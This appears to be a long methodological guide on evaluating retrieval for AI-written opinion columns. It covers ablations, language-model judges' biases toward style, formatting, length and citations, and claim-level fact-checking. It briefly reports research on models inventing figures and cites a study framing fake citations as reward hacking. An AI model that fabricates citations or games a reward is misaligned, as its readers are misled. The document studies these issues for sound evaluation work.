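A newer model can be less cautious than its predecessor. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top overall score on AA-Omniscience in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). But Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that it had a higher hallucination rate than Google's previous flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. A model with a low hallucination rate may also know little. In the September results, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

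These habits can change the result of an ablation. Suppose two models write equally well-supported columns when they have passages. Without passages, one model guesses and fills its column with precise, invented figures. A judge that reads only the text would find little difference between that model's two drafts, while a check against sources would find a large one. The other model holds back and writes a vague column. The judge would find a large difference in specificity between its drafts, while the check would find few false claims in either. The same retrieval store could look worthless or very valuable, depending on the model and the measure.

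It therefore makes sense to count the checkable claims in each draft as well as the share that have support and, if the budget allows, to run at least two models that differ in how often they guess. Test scores are only a rough guide to that difference, because a model can decline a test question but has to write something in every paragraph of a column. A model that rarely guesses on AA-Omniscience may still guess in a column.

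A prompt that tells the model to leave out any fact it is not sure of will push the no-retrieval drafts towards vagueness, and one that demands hard figures will push them towards invention. The best choice is the prompt the newsroom would use in practice, kept the same in all four conditions.

Refusals should stay in the results. Dropping them would leave only the events the model wrote about without retrieval, which would make the no-retrieval condition look better than it is. One solution is to report the refusal rate and give the average scores twice, once with refusals counted as the minimum score and once without them.

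### A similar test on counter-arguments

In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025) compared writing with and without retrieval on much shorter texts. They produced 150 pairs of arguments and counter-arguments, each about three sentences long, from debates on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They chose arguments where facts could contribute meaningfully, so the results may not carry over to columns that rest mainly on values.

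Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with about 7 billion, wrote new counter-arguments. Both are now far behind the best models. In one condition, the model received only the argument. In the other, the system first generated five search queries that questioned the argument's claims, ran them on the web, and added the results, about 5,500 words on average, to the prompt. No condition added irrelevant text, so any difference between the two conditions could come from the content of the results or from the much longer prompt.

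Raters scored the four sets of machine-written counter-arguments and the human-written ones from 1 to 3 on opposition (how strongly the text disputes the argument), relatedness, specificity, factuality and persuasiveness. The human raters, recruited online, scored a sample of 75 texts, or only 15 from each source if the sample was evenly spread. Three LLM judges followed the same instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were closest to the human raters', with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order.

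The human raters' preferences varied by dimension:

| Dimension | Highest rated |
|---|---|
| Opposition | Command R+ without search |
| Relatedness | Both models with search |
| Persuasiveness | Both models with search |
| Factuality | Mistral with search, and Command R+, apparently without it |

Yeginbergen and colleagues do not single out any version as best on specificity. Overall, the human raters ranked the two versions with search highest, and most of the LLM judges ranked Command R+ with search first. The human raters and LLM judges all ranked the human-written counter-arguments last. These were condensed from much longer forum posts, which may have lowered their ranking.

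The factuality result is the most relevant to commentary, and it is less favourable to retrieval than the overall ranking. The larger model apparently did about as well without web access as the smaller one did with it. But the rating form showed only the argument and the counter-arguments, without sources. The score therefore measures how factual a text seemed, and raters could have given a 3 to a text that stated invented facts confidently.

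The researchers also checked how much the models used the search results. They compared the counter-arguments with these results sentence by sentence for similarity of meaning, and treated similarity above 70% as a sign that the model had used the evidence. By this measure, Command R+ used the evidence in 82% of its counter-arguments and Mistral in 51%.

Nearly half of Mistral's texts "with retrieval" showed no clear sign of it, so Mistral's average gain probably understates how much the evidence helped when the model used it. Dropping the other texts would still be a mistake, because a model may ignore evidence most often on the hardest topics. A fair comparison keeps every draft in its original condition and reports how often the model used the retrieved evidence.

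Similarity to a search result also doesn't prove that the model used it, since the model may have learned the same fact in training. Running the same measure on the drafts written without search would show how often this happens. If 30% of those also matched the search results, the 51% would be much weaker evidence of use. Yeginbergen and colleagues don't report this baseline.

Raters in their study sometimes preferred general answers to evidence-based ones, which is the finding that most complicates designing a test. Without search, Command R+ wrote more general responses, and raters often found these more plausible than counter-arguments built on facts. On controversial topics, the models tended to begin by acknowledging the other side, which took up much of the three sentences. These texts scored better than those that went straight to factual examples. The models also tended to generalise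 on sensitive subjects, including politics and economics, which opinion articles often cover.

The scoring instructions in Xinyu's evaluation rewarded specificity, which may have biased the scores towards drafts with retrieval. Here the bias sometimes favoured drafts without retrieval. A team cannot assume it knows which way an overall quality score is biased, so it needs to measure factual support separately.

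### A plan for 60 events

Suppose a newsroom is testing one model with a cutoff in January 2026, and the month is now December 2026.

1. An editor selects 60 events by a fixed rule, 30 from the first half of 2025 and 30 from April to November 2026, with a similar mix of subjects in each group.
2. For each event, the editor writes a description of about 150 words, a peg, a main argument and three supporting arguments, and sets a publication date.
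3. The system searches the store once for each supporting argument and keeps the top four passages, so each event has twelve. It ignores records from after the publication date.
4. A journalist who has not seen the system's choices picks up to twelve passages for each event from the same store, under the same date limit. At an hour per event, this takes 60 hours.
5. A program pairs each event with one on a different subject and swaps their passages to create the irrelevant condition.
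6. The model writes one draft per event in each condition, in random order, with its own tools off.

The LLM judge scores every draft twice, because its scores can vary between readings. It also picks the better draft in three pairs for each event: normal retrieval against no retrieval, normal retrieval against irrelevant passages, and expert passages against normal retrieval. It compares each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever draft comes first. Two people score the drafts for 15 of the events to check the judge, and fact-checkers examine up to ten randomly chosen claims in each draft.

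| Task | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 60 events × 4 conditions | 240 |
| Scores from the LLM judge | 240 drafts × 2 readings | 480 |
| Pairwise choices by the LLM judge | 60 events × 3 pairs × 2 orders | 360 |
| Scores from people | 15 events × 4 drafts × 2 people | 120 |
| Claims to check | 240 drafts × 10 claims | 2,400 |

The drafts and the LLM judge's 840 judgements are quick to produce, but checking the claims would take 200 hours at five minutes each. A small team might begin with only the no-retrieval and normal drafts, which would halve the work. Adding a second model would double every number in the table, but it could use the same passages and would take no more of the journalist's time.

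Each event appears in all four conditions, so the analysis can compare drafts about the same event, and the subject's difficulty affects every condition. Whether 60 events are enough depends on how small a difference the newsroom needs to detect. Generating a second draft in every condition for 15 of the events would add 60 drafts and show roughly how much scores vary between identical runs.

The whole procedure should be tried on six extra events before the journalist spends 60 hours in the archive. Those 24 drafts should be enough to reveal a search tool that is still on or a prompt that produces complaints about missing passages.

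## Scoring evidence with a language-model judge, and how style affects the score

The LLM judge in the plan for 60 events is useful only if its evidence score rises when the evidence improves and stays the same when only the prose improves. Researchers have found judges that fail each of these conditions, and judges differ so much that a newsroom has to test the one it plans to use.

### How a rubric judge works

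A rubric is a written guide to what deserves each mark. In single scoring, the judge receives one column and the rubric, writes a short justification and ends with a number that a program can extract. A rubric for evidence might look like this:

- 9–10: every supporting argument has specific evidence that bears directly on it.
- 6–8: most arguments have evidence, but some of it is general or only loosely relevant.
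- 3–5: the evidence is thin, or most of it is general.
- 1–2: the column asserts its arguments without evidence.

Scoring drafts one at a time makes it easy to average the scores and compare conditions. But judges tend to use a narrow range of scores, as GPT-4 did in the Xinyu test. If nearly every draft gets a 7 or an 8, small differences in quality don't show up in the scores.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two columns about the same event and picks the better one or declares a tie. This can reveal a difference too small to change a whole-number score, but it doesn't show whether both columns are good or both are bad.

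The order of the two drafts may also matter. Soumik (2026) tested five models as pairwise judges in *Judging the Judges* and found almost no general preference for whichever answer came first, but individual verdicts still flipped when the order changed. A common fix is to run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, this fix lowered accuracy for all five judges because it turned correct verdicts into ties. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. A newsroom that only needs average win rates can count a split verdict as half a win for each draft.

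A detailed rubric alone doesn't make a judge reliable. Soumik compared the verdicts of language-model judges with people's preferences on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. With a minimal prompt, the judges matched the human verdict (one answer, the other or a tie) in 58% to 66% of pairs. Adding a rubric with five criteria changed the agreement rate by −1 to +2.2 percentage points.

A text-only judge can tell whether the Calder column offers evidence for each argument, whether that evidence is about buses in Calder rather than trains somewhere else, and whether two of its figures contradict each other. It can't check whether the 18% figure is accurate, and no rubric can supply the information it would need. So even a careful judge's score of 9 out of 10 means only that the evidence would be strong if it were accurate.

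### The halo effect

In psychology, the halo effect is the tendency to let one good quality raise the scores for others. For example, a teacher who enjoys an essay's style may also give it a higher mark for research. An LLM judge shows the same pattern if it scores a column's evidence higher because the sentences flow well, or lower because they don't.

A correlation between language scores and evidence scores is weak support for a halo effect, because good writers often have good evidence too. The better test is to hold the content fixed, vary the style and see whether scores change for qualities that style shouldn't affect.

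Soumik did this with formatting. For each of 50 questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same answer in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. Soumik measured bias as the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so +1 means that the judge always chose Markdown. Two people, Soumik and a volunteer, then chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs:

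| | Bias towards Markdown, 50 pairs in both orders | Chose Markdown in 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | not tested | 57% |

The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is about chance, so neither version was clearly easier to read. Two annotators are very few, but the gap between 57% and 97% is too wide for that to explain.

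These numbers are a poor guide to how a judge treats newspaper columns, because columns appear as plain paragraphs and the bias depended heavily on the subject. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time. On creative writing, which is closer to a column, the bias ranged from −0.45 to +0.40 across the five judges. Evaluators should therefore strip headings, bullet points and bold type from every draft before judging.

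Soumik's test of padding is more relevant to columns. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. Llama favoured the longer version (+0.44), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24), while GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12). All five judges did well when the extra length was real content, choosing a full answer over the same answer cut to about 40% of its length at least 88% of the time.

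Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the five differed enough that it is hard to predict a newer judge's bias. Using the same word range for all drafts reduces the effect of a preference for length, but a 750-word column can still contain 200 words of padding.

### Changing the wording of an idea

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had the model DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, making the description wordier, grander or more confident. Others changed the substance by removing the support for the idea, introducing a logical flaw or adding real information. A few combined weak substance with persuasive wording. LLM judges then scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

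The researchers' style bias index is the average absolute difference between the score for a restyled idea and the score for a neutral paraphrase of it. The index averaged 0.57 points across four general-purpose judges. It was highest for clarity, at 1.19, followed by feasibility, at 0.70.

Rewording a research plan can legitimately change its clarity score, since a wordier text may be harder to follow, but it shouldn't change the feasibility score, because describing a plan more confidently doesn't make it easier to carry out. Similarly, a judge of commentary would be flawed if its evidence score changed when only the style of the writing did.

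The index ignores whether scores rise or fall, so it can show that they are unstable but not that grand wording raises them. Random variation between two readings of the same text would also increase the index. Annotators examined 320 pairs of original and rewritten ideas and found that 93.1% kept the original substance, so some of the shift in scores may reflect changed content.

A more direct test paired a strong idea in plain wording with a weak idea in persuasive wording. On average, the four judges scored the strong idea higher in 55% of pairs, with ties counted as failures. The rate varied widely between judges. With no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the strong idea higher in 94% of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 75%, and Llama-3.1-8B, an older small model, in 1%.

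A judge can also look unbiased because its scores barely vary. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had a style bias index of only 0.08 when it received a fixed set of abstracts as background. In that condition, it gave nearly everything the same score and never scored the stronger idea higher.

These experiments used ordinary sentences, so they are a better guide to commentary than the Markdown results are. But research ideas are a different kind of text, and accuracy of evidence is not one of the five qualities.

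### What citations do to preferences

Retrieval drafts often include links or reference numbers, which can affect a reader's verdict even if the reader doesn't follow them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who had asked a question and compared two anonymous answers from AI systems, nearly all with web search. For about 800 conversations, an LLM-based program judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

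The researchers then estimated how these counts related to the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the chance that one answer beats another from the differences between them. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In the standard form of this model, being one unit higher on the normalised scale multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.34 for supporting citations and 1.31 for irrelevant ones. Against an otherwise equal answer, its chance of winning would be 57.2% for supporting citations and 56.7% for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

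Voters rewarded a citation almost equally whether or not it supported the claim. However, the analysis is correlational, and voters may have liked answers with many citations for other reasons. Longer answers also did better.

Miroyan and colleagues ran another test that resembles a retrieval ablation. On a general chat site, they compared a Gemini model with web search to the same model without it, with inline citations turned off. In 544 comparisons, people preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, and the other 245 were ties. The search version won significantly more often, however, on requests to look up a fact. Most questions on a general site don't need fresh information, so the near-even overall result doesn't show that retrieval is useless for commentary.

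*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated pattern in answers to scientific questions. In its main dataset, researchers had chosen between two answers 12,249 times and could consult the cited sources. Four LLM judges compared the same pairs without access to the sources. Hou and colleagues estimated the effects of citation count and citation diversity (how evenly the citations spread over different sources), controlling for length and content.

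The human experts preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase for count lowered it by 3.5 points. Diversity had a larger effect with the four LLM judges, raising the chance by 5.2 to 7.5 points. The increase in count lowered the chance by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge, and by 2.1 points with Llama, but had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen.

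The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues included source diversity in the same calculation as citation count, so their negative result for count may mostly reflect readers' irritation at repeated citations of the same few sources. Their readers were also specialists, whereas anyone could vote in Search Arena.

In a smaller dataset of 169 pairs, Hou and colleagues introduced errors into the reference list of one answer without changing its text. Wrong years or scrambled titles reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Attaching each title to another entry's web address reduced it by 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for two of the four judges. The judges reacted more to references that looked wrong than to links that led to the wrong page, although a wrong link may be the more serious fault for a reader trying to check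 a claim.

An evaluator can't predict from these results whether citations will raise or lower a draft's score with a particular judge. This is another reason to remove citations from the judge's copies, though fact-checkers still need the full versions.

### Counter-arguments and fact-checking articles

*Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024), an early study of persuasive writing, shows how hard it is to change only the style of a text. The researchers gave language models posts from the ChangeMyView forum and snippets of evidence, mainly from news stories and Wikipedia. They asked for counter-arguments that were written plainly, reported facts, or put questions to the reader. The best model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now obsolete.

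When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 for either of the special styles, the overlap in wording between its text and the human-written counter-argument fell from 0.33 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the fall must be due to phrasing, but Verma and colleagues also report that the styled versions contained fewer specific details. Asking for a livelier column may therefore also change its evidence.

Readers ranked the human-written counter-arguments above GPT-3.5's. Verma and colleagues conclude that readers preferred GPT-3.5's questioning style to its evidence-based style, but the evidence-based style had the better mean rank (2.56 versus 2.93, where lower is better). The two averages may come from separate rankings, so the study is weak evidence for a preference either way.

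A fact-checking article is closer to commentary because it has to build an argument from evidence. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan, Corney et al., 2026) presents QRAFT, a system that writes such articles from a claim, a verdict and a set of source documents. One model plans the article, another writes it, and a third generates an editor's questions about the draft. The paper compares QRAFT with a single prompt to GPT-4o-mini and with Storm, a system for writing encyclopedia-style articles. All three had the same documents, so the comparison is about how a system uses evidence rather than whether it has any.

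An LLM judge called Prometheus-2 scored the articles on a test set of 1,227 claims. Professional fact-checkers scored articles on 12 claims about climate change, including the published originals, without knowing who or what had written them. All scores are out of 5:

| | Evidence, LLM judge | Evidence, fact-checkers | Fit to publish, fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, single prompt | 4.11 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
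| Storm | 4.32 | 3.29 | 2.00 |
| QRAFT | 4.56 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Human-written original | not scored | 4.79 | 4.83 |

The judge ranked QRAFT first for its presentation of evidence and the single prompt last of the three. The fact-checkers scored the single prompt 0.17 points higher than QRAFT, but with only 12 claims, that difference could easily be chance. The human-written articles led QRAFT by a much larger margin, 1.34 points. On an automated measure of factual accuracy, QRAFT scored 0.83 and the single prompt 0.74.

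The fact-checkers' comments help explain the disagreement. Sahnan and colleagues report that the fact-checkers found QRAFT's and Storm's articles overloaded with details that didn't help explain the verdict. One QRAFT article gave the amount of carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels but never connected it to the claim being checked, that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. On average, QRAFT cited more than 90% of the available sources and the single prompt cited about 30%, but the fact-checkers saw no advantage in how QRAFT presented its evidence.

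An opinion editor would probably object to a column that lists five passenger statistics without explaining why fares caused the decline in ridership. A judge that rewards the quantity of evidence would miss this fault, which retrieval makes more likely.

### Testing a judge with four versions of a column

Before using a judge to compare drafts, an evaluator can find out what moves its evidence score by crossing two styles with two sets of facts:

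1. Choose a column whose claims a fact-checker has confirmed, and list the checkable ones. Suppose there are eight.
2. Make an altered version by changing all eight facts. Replace each figure, date or name with a false one that is equally precise and equally plausible.
3. Rewrite the true version in clumsy prose, with awkward word order and poor transitions, but keep all eight claims and about the same length.
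4. Make the same eight alterations in the clumsy version.
5. Have a second person compare all four versions with the list of claims.
6. Score each version several times, in a new session each time, and average the results.

The sentence about Calder's buses would appear in these forms:

- Fluent and true: "In the year after the January 2024 fare rise, Calder's buses lost 18% of their passengers."
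- Fluent and altered: "In the year after the March 2023 fare rise, Calder's buses lost 21% of their passengers."
- Clumsy and true: "It was 18% of their passengers that Calder's buses, in the year following the fare rise of January 2024, lost."
- Clumsy and altered: the same clumsy sentence with March 2023 and 21%.

The alterations shouldn't make the argument look weaker. If the 18% became 1%, the judge could lower the column's score without detecting that the number is false, because a 1% loss is poor evidence that higher fares drive people away. Making some figures larger and others smaller helps to balance this effect.

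Suppose the judge gives these average scores for evidence, out of 10:

| | True facts | Altered facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent prose | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Clumsy prose | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Average | 7.35 | 7.05 | |

The style effect is the difference between the row averages, 8.0 − 6.4 = 1.6 points. The fact effect is the difference between the column averages, 7.35 − 7.05 = 0.3 points. Style affects this judge's evidence score more than five times as much as truth does. The judge also gives the fluent article with eight false claims 1.3 points more than the clumsy article with no false claims.

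The fact effect here is 0.2 points in fluent prose and 0.4 in clumsy prose. If the same pattern appeared across many columns, it would suggest that good writing hides errors. One column is not enough to establish that, or to estimate either main effect reliably. Ten or more columns on different subjects would be a reasonable start.

The result puts a rough limit on how much of a retrieval gain can come from greater accuracy. Suppose that retrieval drafts beat no-retrieval drafts by 1.5 points with the same judge. Changing every checkable claim from false to true is worth only about 0.3 points, so accuracy can't explain most of the 1.5. The remainder has to come from something else the judge responds to, such as more relevant evidence, more detail or better prose. (This assumes that the drafts resemble the test columns and contain a similar number of claims.)

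A fifth version, which is fluent and true but vague, helps separate the effect of detail from that of other features. It uses sentences such as "Fewer people took the bus after fares went up." If it scores 6.3, detail adds 1.8 points to the score, and an article with invented figures (7.9) will outscore one that leaves figures out (6.3).

The choice of facts also matters. A judge may notice a wrong date for a famous election but miss a wrong passenger count for Calder's buses. Reporting the fact effect separately for well-known and obscure facts prevents a few famous ones from making the judge look more capable than it is.

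*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies a similar logic to seven LLM judges, using some edits that changed the quality being judged and should have altered the verdict, and others that should have made no difference. To make the judges comparable, the researchers set a threshold for each so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but registered only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, registered 56.1% of the relevant edits.

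These judges changed their verdict on 5.5% of the irrelevant edits and were almost six times as likely to change it when an edit was meaningful. But they would also have scored well on a test of style alone, so the four-version test has to include altered facts.

These judges were stable, whereas Ji and colleagues found large style effects. The difference could come from how the studies measured the effect, since a score can move by half a point without changing the verdict. The two studies also used different models and edits.

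### Reducing the effect of style

Telling the judge to ignore style is the simplest remedy, but it has little effect. When Ji and colleagues prompted the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring, the average style bias index barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.58. The share of pairs in which strong ideas in plain wording beat weak ideas in persuasive wording rose from 55% to 57%. Hou and colleagues added a sentence warning their judges against length bias, and at least 97% of the decisions stayed the same.

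Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict works somewhat better. In Soumik's experiment, it reduced Claude's bias towards Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But it also made four of the five judges more favourable to padding, with GPT-4o's bias moving from −0.04 to +0.26. An evaluator who adopts this prompt should repeat the padding test with it.

Ji and colleagues had more success when they trained a separate model to describe the style of each text and warn the judge about it. The plain, strong idea won more often, in 90% of pairs, but the style bias index fell only to 0.50. The method needs training examples from the same kind of writing, and few newsrooms will have thousands of restyled columns. When a language model without this training supplied the warnings, the style bias index rose to 1.00, probably because the judges overcorrected.

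If a judge grades style and evidence in one reply, it may first call the article "elegant and persuasive", and those words can then influence its evidence score. Grading the two in separate sessions removes this influence. Style can still affect the evidence score, though, because the judge sees the same prose when it grades the evidence.

A stronger form of separation is to give the evidence judge only a plain list of each argument and its evidence, which a program extracts from the column. The fluent and clumsy versions of the Calder column should then produce nearly the same input. The extraction can go wrong, for example by dropping "in the year after" from the passenger claim, so a person should compare some of the lists with the columns. Running the four versions through the whole procedure will show how much of the style effect remains.

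**Yes-or-no questions.** An evaluator can replace the single score with small questions that have definite answers:

- Does each supporting argument have at least one piece of evidence?
- Does the evidence concern the same place and group of people as the argument?
- Does the column explain how the evidence supports the argument?
- Does the column give a figure for the passenger loss?

A program adds up the judge's answers. The judge's general impression can affect the score less than it would if the judge had to choose between a 7 and an 8, and an editor who disagrees with a result can see which answer caused it.

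Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, used three LLM judges to grade answers about customs rules in Bangladesh that had changed over time. The judges answered fixed yes-or-no questions about each answer, and a program calculated the score from their majority answers. If a question had a single correct date and the answer got it wrong, the score was zero, however well the rest read. Two experts who rescored the answers agreed with the judges 94% of the time on average.

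The judges in that study were given the correct answer. A text-only judge has no such reference, and splitting the task into smaller parts doesn't supply one. The method works for relevance, coverage and reasoning, but the judge or a person needs the sources to assess truth or support.

**Statistical control.** The remaining option is to leave the scores as they are and estimate how much of the gap between two conditions goes with measurable features of style. For each event, the evaluator subtracts the no-retrieval draft's score from the retrieval draft's, does the same for features such as length and number of details, and fits an equation:

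score difference = *a* + *b* × (difference in details) + *c* × (difference in length)

Here *a* is the score gap that the equation predicts between a draft written with retrieval and one written without it, if both have the same length and number of details. Suppose that retrieval drafts score 1.5 points higher, contain nine more details on average and are equally long, and that *b* is estimated at 0.12 points per detail. The extra details then account for 9 × 0.12 = 1.08 points, and *a* is the remaining 0.42.

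The 0.42 is an unreliable estimate of the true benefit of retrieval. Retrieval is partly meant to supply details, and a column with nine more correct and relevant facts is usually better, so subtracting the effect of those details can remove a real improvement along with the bias. The equation may also leave some bias in, because it controls only for measured features, and rhythm and tone are hard to measure. With 60 events, estimates for more than a few features will be very imprecise. Most importantly, the equation treats an invented 18% and a documented 18% as the same detail. Counting invented and documented details separately would fix this, but someone would first have to check each detail against a source.

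## Checking each factual claim against its source

Automated fact-checkers, like human ones, work through an article one claim at a time. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split machine-written biographies into short factual statements and measured what share of them Wikipedia supported. SAFE, from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), also rewrote each statement to make sense on its own and searched Google for evidence. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracted only verifiable statements, which suits texts that mix facts with opinion or advice. Claimify, from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), added a test for ambiguity and left out sentences whose meaning was unclear even in context.

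Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, found 300 evaluation metrics in 134 papers on text that cites its evidence, and sorted the metrics into seven dimensions. A newsroom can manage with four simple ones. All four depend on a good list of claims, which is hard to draw up for opinion writing.

### Turning a paragraph into claims

Here is a paragraph from the invented column about Calder's buses:

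> The council says the new fares are reasonable. It said the same in January 2024, and within a year the buses had lost 18% of their passengers. Do councillors not know that most of those people have no car? What a triumph for a city that promised to cut traffic! If fares rise again, the night buses will be gone by 2028.

**Splitting.** The checker lists everything the paragraph asserts, including what it asserts indirectly:

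1. The council says the new fares are reasonable.
2. The council said the January 2024 fares were reasonable.
3. The buses lost 18% of their passengers within a year.
4. The fare rise caused the loss.
5. Most of those people have no car.
6. The city promised to cut traffic.
7. The outcome is a failure.
8. If fares rise again, the night buses will be gone by 2028.

The fifth claim comes from a rhetorical question. A program that skips questions because they assert nothing would miss it, although the columnist clearly expects readers to believe it. The seventh comes from the ironic phrase "what a triumph". A program that reads the phrase literally would list the opposite claim, that the city has succeeded, and might then mark the columnist wrong for it.

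The third claim could be split into two, one about the loss and one about its size. If the true figure is 8%, splitting it means the column has one correct claim out of two instead of zero out of one. Either rule is defensible, but the checker has to apply the same one to every draft and shouldn't know which drafts used retrieval.

The seventh claim comes off the list because it is a value judgement, and the prediction about night buses comes off because no source can confirm it yet. "The transit agency expects to close the night routes by 2028" would stay, since the agency's documents could show whether it expects that.

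The causal claim should also stay among the claims to be checked. It needs a source that connects the loss to the fares, such as a survey of former passengers or a comparison with a similar city that kept its fares flat. Showing that one event followed the other isn't enough. Many causal claims will fail for lack of such a source, but classing them as opinion would favour the columns that argue most freely from weak evidence.

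In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which tested answers about videos, annotators agreed less on which statements were verifiable than on whether the evidence supported them. They disagreed mainly because one annotator would miss a subtle claim that the other had caught. Two people should therefore mark the checkable claims separately and compare their lists before anyone looks for sources.

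**Restoring context** turns "The buses had lost 18% of their passengers" into "In the year after the January 2024 fare rise, Calder's buses lost 18% of their passengers." The fifth claim is harder, because "those people" could mean the passengers who left or bus passengers in general. If the rest of the column doesn't show which is meant, the checker can test both readings and record the ambiguity, because choosing whichever reading has a source would make the column look better supported than it is.

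The rest of the column can clarify what a claim means but can't count as evidence for it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies a similar rule to answers about clinical guidelines. It instructs the LLM judge to use the original question for context, such as which patients the answer concerns, but never as evidence.

### Finding the source

If the column cites a source for the claim, the checker opens it. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, distinguishes between sources that don't exist, sources that the report misrepresents, and sources that don't apply to the point at issue.

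Programs often misjudge whether a cited source exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic verification step agreed with people's labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because the program couldn't distinguish sources that don't exist from sources its databases don't cover. News stories behind paywalls cause the same problem. "Source not reached" should therefore be a provisional label, and the claim should go to a person who can get access through a subscription or library.

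Quotations need a word-for-word comparison. According to *ResearchQA* (2026), an exact text search fails on text badly extracted from a PDF, while a search for similar meaning passes invented quotations on the right topic. A practical compromise is to search by meaning for the closest passage and have a person compare the wording.

Some claims will have no citation, and these may include the ones that most need it. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed people and 11 language models pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence should have a citation. People chose sentences with numbers 61.9% of the time, and the models chose them between 48.0% and 61.6% of the time, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 close to the human rate. The checker searches for a source for each uncited claim, within a fixed limit such as three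 queries and five minutes. Without a limit, a checker who likes a draft could keep searching until they find a source.

A source may also support a fact that is irrelevant to the argument. Suppose the Calder column adds that the council spent £2 million on a new roof for the town hall. The accounts may confirm the figure, but the roof has no bearing on whether higher fares drive passengers away. Such a claim counts as supported and gets a separate mark for relevance, because a single label for both would not show which one the draft lacks.

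### Supported, contradicted or not verifiable

An unsupported claim is either contradicted, because a source shows it to be wrong, or unverifiable, because the search finds nothing that settles it. An unverifiable claim may still be true. For example, the search may find nothing on whether Calder's bus passengers own cars because nobody has asked them.

A source often supports only part of a claim, so the checker needs a rule for mixed cases. *Verifiable by Construction* tells its judge to label a claim contradicted if the quotation contradicts any part of it, even if the quotation supports the rest. When the choice between two labels is unclear, the judge picks the one less favorable to the claim.

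It is easy to label a claim "supported" when the source merely looks right. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) sorts such errors into types, which might look like this for the 18% figure:

- **Wrong subject.** The source describes buses in Calder County, which a different agency runs.
- **Wrong property.** Ticket revenue fell by 18%, and passenger numbers fell by less.
- **Pieces that don't add up.** One story gives the date of the fare rise and another gives an 18% fall, but that fall took place over three years.
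- **Defeating context.** The next paragraph of the source says that the agency changed how it counts passengers that year.

LLM judges can also mishandle claims that come from satirical or fabricated news sites. In some cases in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the evidence showed that a claim had started on such a site. The correct label was "refuted", and a person would see at once that an invented story can't support a column, but the LLM judge gave no verdict because the passages didn't discuss the supposed event.

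### Four measures

Once every claim has a label, four numbers describe the draft:

- **Support rate** = supported claims ÷ checkable claims
- **Citation coverage** = checkable claims with at least one supporting citation ÷ checkable claims
- **Citation precision** = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations
- **Supported claims per 100 words** = 100 × supported claims ÷ words

Contradicted and unverifiable claims both lower a draft's support rate, so it helps to also report them separately. If two citations support a claim only together, both count as supporting it.

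Suppose that three drafts of the Calder column each run to 750 words. One comes from the model without retrieval, one from the model with retrieval, and one from a cautious model that avoids details:

| | No retrieval | Retrieval | Vague draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Supported | 4 | 15 | 2 |
| Not supported | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Support rate | 50% | 75% | 100% |
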